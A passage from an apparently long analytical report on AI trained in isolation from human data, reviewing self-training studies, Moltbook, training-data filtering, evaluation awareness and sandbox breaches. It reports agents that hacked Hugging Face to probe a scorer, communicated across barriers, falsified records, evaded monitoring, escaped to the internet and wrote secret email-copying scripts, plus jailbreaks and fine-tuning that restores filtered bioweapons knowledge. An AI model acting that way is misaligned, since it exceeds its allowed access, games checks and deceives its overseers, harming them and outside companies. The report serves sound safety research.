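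Sampling does not favor unsafe behaviour by itself. If training sets each behaviour's new probability to its share of the batch, a behaviour with a probability of 0.001 disappears 37% of the time, but in the other cases its average probability rises to about 0.0016, so the overall average stays the same. Rare unsafe behaviours can disappear in the same way. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests, compliance is more likely to disappear than refusal.

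The argument is more convincing when training never includes harmful requests. A model that writes and solves only mathematics problems gets no practice at refusing, so if this training weakens its refusals, nothing in the loop will restore them.

The loss of rare cases also causes model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and the text eventually became nonsense. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human data in each round.

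Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such results depend on throwing away old data. When they added each generation's output to all the earlier data, the models did not collapse. For linear regression, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. Both papers measured how well models fit real data, not whether they behaved safely. But the agents in Wang and colleagues' proof also train only on their latest batch, an assumption the reply casts doubt on.

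A closed system could keep its early data or a copy of its original weights without new human contact. It would then still contain everything the original model had learned about human standards, and could use the copy to correct itself. The proof excludes such a system by definition, because its next state would depend on the original model as well as its current state. The result therefore applies only to systems that discard their early data and original weights, which many systems isolated from people need not do.

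### Twenty rounds without a comparison

Wang and colleagues also experimented with two systems built on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both improved through reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed a topic in each round and stored summaries of their discussion in memory.

The proof assumes that agents adjust their weights to make their own samples more likely. Neither system learns this way. Reinforcement learning also uses reward, so it can make a common behaviour rare or a rare one common, and a growing memory can change what a model does without changing its weights. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem, though it could still reveal a real problem.

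After each of 20 rounds, the researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, using a method that searches for text to add to a request to make a model comply. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and more attacks succeeded. Its score also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster.

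The attacks already worked well before the loop began, with a starting score of 3.6. More importantly, Wang and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a system that received outside correction, or with one that trained for just as long on human-written problems, so the decline could come from isolation or from further training in general. They also don't report whether the agents got better at their tasks, so it is unclear whether the agents improved while becoming less safe or just deteriorated.

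The reinforcement-learning system followed the Dr. Zero framework, which is not closed in its original form. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) removed human-written questions and answers, but gave both the questioner and the solver a search engine over English Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they kept the search engine. If they did, their agents could read human text throughout, and the drop in truthfulness would be hard to attribute to isolation. If they removed it, they tested a method substantially different from the original.

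Twenty rounds is also far more than the three for which Yue and colleagues report results with Dr. Zero. They found little or no benefit from further rounds, and the average accuracy of the larger of their two models fell from 37.2% to 36.0% in the third.

### People behind the posts on Moltbook

The rest of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They treat it as a closed society and interpret its strangest threads as signs of decay. Agents joined a mock religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. Agents also praised a post that urged machines to throw off human control, and some added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. One agent proposed replacing English with a code of 256 symbols, and others suggested improvements.

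But people were involved in Moltbook throughout. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's operator writes files that set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that the site did not restrict human participation, and that the study could not distinguish autonomous accounts from those that people directed or operated.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested autonomy, and a result above 1 suggested human influence. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3%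 looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

Li traced six themes that had attracted public attention, and none of them began with a clearly autonomous account. The founder of Crustafarianism posted irregularly. Wang and colleagues name the account WinWard as the author of the post against human control. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all on a single day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, though their comments varied enough that there may have been several operators.

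The percentages are rough because an autonomous agent may post irregularly after a technical fault, and a person can schedule posts. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which accounts had to log in again, but Li reports in one part of the paper that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that automated ones did. Still, the case against treating Moltbook as closed doesn't depend on the exact figures.

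Moltbook also lacked the process the proof describes, because its agents were not retraining their models on each other's posts. It had little of the prolonged interaction that Wang and colleagues think weakens safety training, since 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. The threads show that agents will go along with a dangerous premise, but we can't tell how many of the agents were following their operators' instructions.

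### Self-written programming exercises

A better test would use a system that actually improves itself without guidance about safety. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Absolute Zero*. A single language model invents short programming puzzles and then solves them. In each puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers.

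The model also earns a reward for inventing useful puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

so the best puzzles are ones that it can solve, but only rarely. Without any human-written exercises, this training raised the average mathematics scores of two models with seven billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

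The loop takes in some outside information, because running a program can reveal facts the model didn't know. But running a program doesn't show whether the model should help someone write a virus. Absolute Zero can therefore get better at programming while remaining isolated from human safety standards, which is the kind of isolation that matters to Wang and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced a potentially worrying chain of thought during training, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In their published example, the model was devising a puzzle and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The aim of outsmarting machines matches its assignment, since training rewarded it more for puzzles that a model would usually fail. The remark about humans is harder to explain that way. But one sample doesn't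 show how common such remarks were, or whether Llama would have made them before this training.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the effect on safety more systematically. They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They tested four Absolute Zero models on 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and also gave the two programming models 160 requests for malicious code.

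| Starting model | Safe replies on HarmBench, before and after | Refusals to write malicious code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All four models got worse. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two smaller ones and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. They report that this kind of decline occurs even when the self-generated data contains nothing explicitly harmful. However, these were base models, which had not gone through the usual training to become assistants. They gave unsafe replies to about a third of the HarmBench requests from the start, so the results are weaker evidence of how well thorough safety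 training would hold up.

A larger drop occurred without any change to a model's weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. When given these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% before. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Since the weights had not changed, an operator could have restored the original behaviour by deleting the notes. The model had kept its safety knowledge, contrary to Wang and colleagues' account of irreversible decay.

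Feedback caused another failure. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and it began offering them inappropriately, a problem that more ratings of the same kind would not have fixed.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also tests agents before and after they practise on benign tasks. Such a design can show that safety changed during self-training, but not whether the same amount of practice on human-written tasks would have changed it just as much.

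### Anchoring a model to its starting point

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero's method and another self-training method. Before this training, the models refused between 96% and 99% of harmful requests. Without any safety measure, the refusal rate fell to about 70–75%. Most of the decline occurred in the first 200 steps, and the rate had levelled off by the end.

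In a second version, the reward also included a safety score from a separate model. This reduced the decline but slowed the gains in ability. In a third version, the researchers identified the features, or patterns of internal activity, that contributed most to the original model's refusals, which were less than 2% of the features they examined. When they switched off these features in the Llama model, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

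They then trained the model to maximize

task reward − λ × change in the safety features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the change is measured from the original model. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they had without the penalty. The researchers report the same result for a larger model and for training runs of up to 5,000 steps.

If this result holds up, it is a practical counterexample to the trilemma over the range tested. The models kept learning from their own exercises and kept refusing harmful requests, though nobody corrected them during training. People supplied 1,429 harmful prompts for finding the safety features, but only before training began. The version with a safety reward used outside judgement at every stage and preserved less safety, so the amount of outside correction did not decide the outcome.

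Liu and colleagues' results call for caution, partly because their paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. They also report a refusal rate of around 90% for one model at 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with a rate above 95% at 0.1. At the higher setting, the models could refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The tests used plain harmful requests, not determined attacks, and refusing plain requests is only a small part of behaving safely. The study did not train a comparison model on human-written exercises, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety training, so the decline may have little to do with who wrote the exercises.

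### What the proposed remedies could do

Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies but did not test them. They explain the loss of safety as an increase in entropy, or disorder, by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics. In their proof, however, the agents' output concentrates on fewer behaviours, which usually lowers its entropy. The remedies show the same confusion, since one is meant to release entropy and another to preserve it.

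The remedy meant to release entropy makes agents forget by deleting old memories or gradually weakening their weights. Deleting bad notes would probably have helped Shao and colleagues' programming agent. But indiscriminate forgetting could erase what the model originally learned from people, and an isolated system cannot relearn it.

Another suggestion is to make the agents' output more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more probable. In a choice between two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the probability of a rare behaviour from 0.001 to about 0.03, so it would almost certainly appear in 1,000 samples. Rare unsafe behaviours would also become more common, so the system would need some way to tell safe behaviours from unsafe ones.

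An outside verifier could filter the agents' data before they train on it. Wang and colleagues propose either fixed rules or periodic human review for this. Rules are easy to apply but miss new kinds of failure, while reviewers can recognise some of those failures but can check only a sample. Filtering also can't add good behaviour that the agents never produce. If a model writes only programming puzzles, all of them might pass inspection even as the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, so reviewers would also have to test it on such requests.

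Developers could also regularly compare the agents with the original model and return to an earlier version if they have drifted too far. Liu and colleagues' results make this the most promising of the proposals, and it needs little or no new human input. But distance from the original model is only a proxy for safety, because a system has to change to improve. The comparison also cannot correct faults that the original model already had, and it offers little guidance in situations that model could not have understood. A system that advanced that far would need new judgements from people, so it could no longer develop in isolation.

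## Removing selected human writing from training data

Almost every language model discussed so far started from a broad sample of human writing. Developers can also keep most of that writing and remove the parts they think are harmful. This is a partial form of data isolation, meant to achieve knowledge isolation on a chosen subject.

Some researchers filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, out of models that people might misuse. Others want to remove writing in which AI systems deceive people or resist control, because a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Ordinary practice seems less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and personal information, and lists filters for individual kinds of harm as future work.

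### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To filter the data, they first used another language model to extract technical terms from thousands of scientific papers related to biological weapons. Then they flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the material used in a shorter final stage. A looser filter used a second program to check the flagged documents and kept those the program classified as harmless. The looser filter needed more computation, but it still added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

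The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to such weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model each option separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

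| Training data | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| All flagged documents removed | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Flagged documents checked before removal | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the second score to chance and had little effect on general ability. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work for a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

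### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers of the kind they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

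The 305 million tokens are equal to only about 0.06% of the text the models originally trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data could be the expensive part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker might have to spend a lot on unpublished or carefully selected material, but would avoid that expense if published papers were enough.

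Filtering also did little when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and supplied the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstracts. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what its developers withheld. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, though a model might still help them understand it.

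### Removing and adding text about AI

Developers train language models on a lot of text about AI before training them to act as AI assistants. If most of this text describes machines that scheme against people, a model told that it is an AI might predict scheming and then do it. Some researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their models were the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and were also trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that named AI companies or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, used common technical terms, or contained both a term for an intelligent machine and a word such as "manipulates" anywhere in the text. The filter removed 9.3% of the main training set, including some documents that had little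 to do with AI.

Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. In one set, AI systems declined a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and in the other they took it.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered scenarios from 2,671 of the questions. The other questions came from an AI safety textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI, before and after all the models received the same post-training as chat assistants.

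| Training data | Matched questions, before | Matched questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

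Adding good examples reduced misalignment much more than removing text about AI did. On the matched questions, adding good examples lowered the misalignment rate by about 36 percentage points before post-training, and 29 points of the reduction remained afterwards. Removing text lowered the rate by 14 points, of which 10 remained. When good examples were added, also removing text made little further difference after post-training. However, the models that received good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

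Adding bad examples throughout training raised the misalignment rate only slightly before post-training, and afterwards that model behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. When they added bad examples only in the last 1% of training, the rate rose to 73.5%, and it was still 47.5% after post-training. Adding good examples at the same late stage reduced the rate to 0.9%, though it rose to 14.4% after post-training.

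### How far the effect reaches

Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50%, so the starting rate of 44.7% is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model was the most likely to favour an option because of its position. Some of the apparent benefit of filtering could therefore come from the filtered model's answers depending less on the order of the options. This can't explain a rate of 0.9% or 73.5%, so text about AI clearly can change a model's answers to such questions.

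Whether it changes anything else is less certain. In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks through reinforcement learning, with no safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

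On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as the untouched model or better. The good documents helped more in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the bad ones helped more in a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

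OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment more prominent to the models, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The documents could also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested. This was not a full replication, because OpenAI added the documents after pretraining and didn't test the removal of text about AI. But it used a more capable model and more realistic tests, and the results are evidence against any strong claim that a model's behavior simply follows what it has read about AI.

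The AI Futures Project thinks pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does. One comparison in the original study supports this view. OLMo 2 is a public model of about the same size that had never seen the added documents. After its own post-training, it chose the misaligned action on 13.0% of the matched questions, compared with 12.4% for the model trained on good examples. OLMo 2 differed in many other ways, so this is not a controlled test, but it shows that developers can reach a similar score without adding these documents.

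Good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers can make a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned. After it was fine-tuned on the financial advice, the model with good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

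### More human data or better examples

These experiments don't support the simple argument that a model trained on more human data will have more human values. Tice and colleagues' models all trained on roughly the same amount of text, and changing about 1% of it had a large effect on their answers. The most useful 1% was also written by machines, though ones that had learned from people. At least on these tests, training text about a model's own role seems to matter more than the amount of human writing in the training data.

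It is less clear that adding good examples is generally better than deleting bad ones. The researchers had language models write the added documents to fit the kinds of dilemma in the questions, whereas the filter removed a wide range of documents, from podcast transcripts to technical articles. When they instead added stories with kind AI companions, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, the results were much worse than with the targeted documents. A developer who could not foresee the dilemmas a system would face might get less from good examples than the table suggests.

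Filtering training data is better at preventing a model from learning specific facts than bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues note that when Maini and colleagues filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a detailed scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge, and a model could learn either from many kinds of text.

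### Inferring what is missing

A more capable model might work out what its developers removed. The closest evidence comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary language. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well models of different sizes predicted the effects of mutations.

As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions about viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale. The filtered models improved by only 0.071, or 36% as much, although both sets improved almost equally on other proteins. The larger filtered models therefore learned something about viruses from non-viral data, but they fell further behind the unfiltered models. Most of the difference came from a single family, the retroviruses. According to Maiwald and colleagues, two other groups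 have found that filtering also affects larger language models more than smaller ones.

Even so, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the largest model's performance for about $80 or less. The results are also weak evidence about systems that can reason through a problem at length, run an experiment or ask a question, because a protein model only predicts sequences.

Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and large models can learn from fragments of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models improved when they trained on extra web pages whose words were in random order. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together. With enough computing power, their models also did better when trained on raw web text than on text that had passed the usual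 quality filters. Those filters removed between about half and 98% of the data, far more than the safety filters did, but the finding suggests that deleting text could hurt performance more as developers use more computing power.

A filter probably works better when a model can't infer the missing fact from other facts. Nobody can confidently deduce the result of an unpublished virus experiment from general biology. A model that has read most of the internet could much more easily deduce that its developers monitor it, whereas Cannell's agents would lack even the concept of a computer. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might remove detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's chain of thought. This would be a small-scale version of Kumar and Garrabrant's aim to keep a system from knowing about its overseers. It might hide the particular monitoring method for a while, but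 not the fact that someone is probably watching.

### The cost of ignorance

A model that lacks information about dangerous viruses can't help a doctor recognise one or a laboratory prevent a leak. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a version of the model with access to a restricted database, which should work because filtered models use supplied information well. The developer would have to control both the model and the database, so this wouldn't work for models that anyone can download. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small set of parameters during training. Developers can then remove those parameters from the public version and keep the complete version for trusted users.

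Ignorance of misbehaviour creates a different problem. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems in high-stakes situations, and they think it was probably unaware of many of the considerations involved. Before post-training, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on tests of manipulativeness and other dark personality traits. They attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. Many of the good examples, by contrast, described the harmful option in detail and explained why the AI rejected it. An AI that reviews another system's work for signs of sabotage needs to know what sabotage looks like, and a filter that removed every account of AI misconduct would remove much of that knowledge.

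## What sealed training and test environments have shown in practice

Even if developers hide a monitoring method from a model, it can still have learned that developers test AI systems. This is a problem for contact isolation because developers use sandboxes partly to find out how a system behaves before it can do harm. They also use them to prevent harm during testing. AI companies learned a lot in 2026 about how well sandboxes serve both purposes, but only from systems already trained on human text.

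### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use and asking which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored higher than older models from the same company.

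These scores measure what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they notice on their own. Their unprompted remarks are evidence of what they notice. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being in a test 20% of the time at one point in its training and 80% of the time later. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on six models and found that, in all six, internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

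A model that recognises a test might behave better because people are watching, worse because actions in a simulation seem to have no consequences, or no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that in open models, the ability to detect a test and the tendency to act differently because of it can diverge substantially. But Li and colleagues cite some causal evidence that recognition affects behaviour. In several studies, researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and this changed how safely the models behaved.

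A simple calculation shows how misleading a test could be. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. If it suspects a test in a fraction s of test scenarios and a fraction d of real situations, then

real rate ÷ measured rate = (1 − d) ÷ (1 − s)

If the model is suspicious in two thirds of the test scenarios and never in real use, it misbehaves three times as often in real use as in the test. If it is suspicious in 95% of the scenarios, it misbehaves 20 times as often in real use. If it always recognises the test, the testers see no misbehaviour, however common it is in real use.

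The test is accurate if s and d are equal, even if both are high. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about some high-stakes tasks, which may look like tests wherever a model encounters them. If the model will do the same tasks in real use, its suspicion there should be similar, and the test can still be representative. Suspicion that comes from an unrealistic test environment is more of a problem because it disappears in real use.

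### Agents that have never heard of tests

Cannell's simulated worlds are meant to avoid this problem, since an agent with no concept of computing is unlikely to suspect that it is in a software test. Language models' ability to recognise tests doesn't refute this idea, because those models have read about AI testing and his agents would not have.

However, reinforcement learning may also encourage a system to think about how people assess it. Li and colleagues cite a report that such reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities. Because o3 had learned from human text, it already had the concepts it needed for this reasoning. But any system rewarded by a scorer can benefit from learning how the scorer works, even if it has never learned from human text.

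Behaviour can change outside a test even when the system has not detected that it was being tested, as happened with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Knowledge isolation could stop an agent from behaving well only for its testers, but it would not prevent goal misgeneralisation. It could even make misgeneralisation more likely, because a fantasy world without modern humans or computers resembles our world less than an ordinary test does.

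The final system in Cannell's plan would learn about AI testing along with the rest of human culture. Sandbox tests on systems without that knowledge could not show how the final system would behave once it had it.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran mostly on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI says it had reduced their safeguards for the tests. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days.

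OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the outside world. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

The agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. OpenAI did not use a scorer of that kind, so knowing exactly how it scored the tasks would not have been enough to predict the attack.

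This was specification gaming by agents that knew they were in an evaluation. This knowledge gave them a scorer to investigate and did not make them behave well. They also knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but one reasoned that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But ethical concerns rarely changed the agents' actions, and none of them tried to alert a human.

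The agents probably learned some of what they used from human writing, and they read a research paper about the test while taking it. A system trained without human data would at first know much less about computer networks and the companies that run them, but it could still be given an impossible task and trained to maximize a score. Those two conditions seem to have given the July agents much of their motive, so data isolation might have made such an attack harder without removing the reason for it.

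### Reading what the agents left behind

Detailed records may not be enough for people to study what a system does in its sandbox, as supporters of isolation hope to do. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, but found them hard to understand. The agents had developed their own conventions for messages, which meant little without a lot of context. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to do much of the reading, which cost about $400,000.

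Those reading agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records. All the falsifications they noticed were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people rather than the scorer. But if a system can rewrite the record of what it did in a sandbox, an observer can't learn much from that sandbox.

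OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents had access to Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19. By then Hugging Face had locked out the remaining agents.

### Other breaches and the September pause

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Wijk and colleagues describe one from early July, when OpenAI investigated agents that were misusing an internal system. OpenAI then replaced the system, which erased the messages the agents had left for each other, and restarted its experiments on July 7. By the next day, new agents had again found ways to communicate. Similar models under similar pressure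 arrived at the same behaviour without access to the old messages, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke.

In other cases, the agents did not have to break out of anything. OpenAI describes one test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, and another in which the testing company Irregular meant to isolate them but set up the environment incorrectly. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. Because the Institute allowed internet access, its test can't show whether sandboxes can contain agents. It does show how agents may behave without a barrier, which is closer to the conditions they will work in after release.

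Predicting or detecting a failure evidently doesn't guarantee that developers can stop it. In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades the company had made after July were insufficient.

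OpenAI then built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack them, as it explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The attacking agents still escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it found no way to reach the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. Routes that are difficult to exploit may remain, and they matter more as models improve.

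Outside reviewers METR and Redwood also reported in October that agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

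### From cases to rates

These cases prove that agents trained on human data can get past barriers that a leading company expected to hold, but they are much weaker evidence about how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and only about 1,200 used the main message board, so most apparently did not take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Neither figure gives the probability that an agent will break out in ordinary use. People also investigate dramatic failures more than uneventful runs or breaches that nobody noticed.

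The cases also don't show what caused the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how it arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects training the model to resist malicious instructions may have contributed, but isn't sure. To learn whether human data makes such behaviour more or less likely, researchers would need to test equally capable systems trained with and without that data in the same environment, but no general system trained without human data is available.

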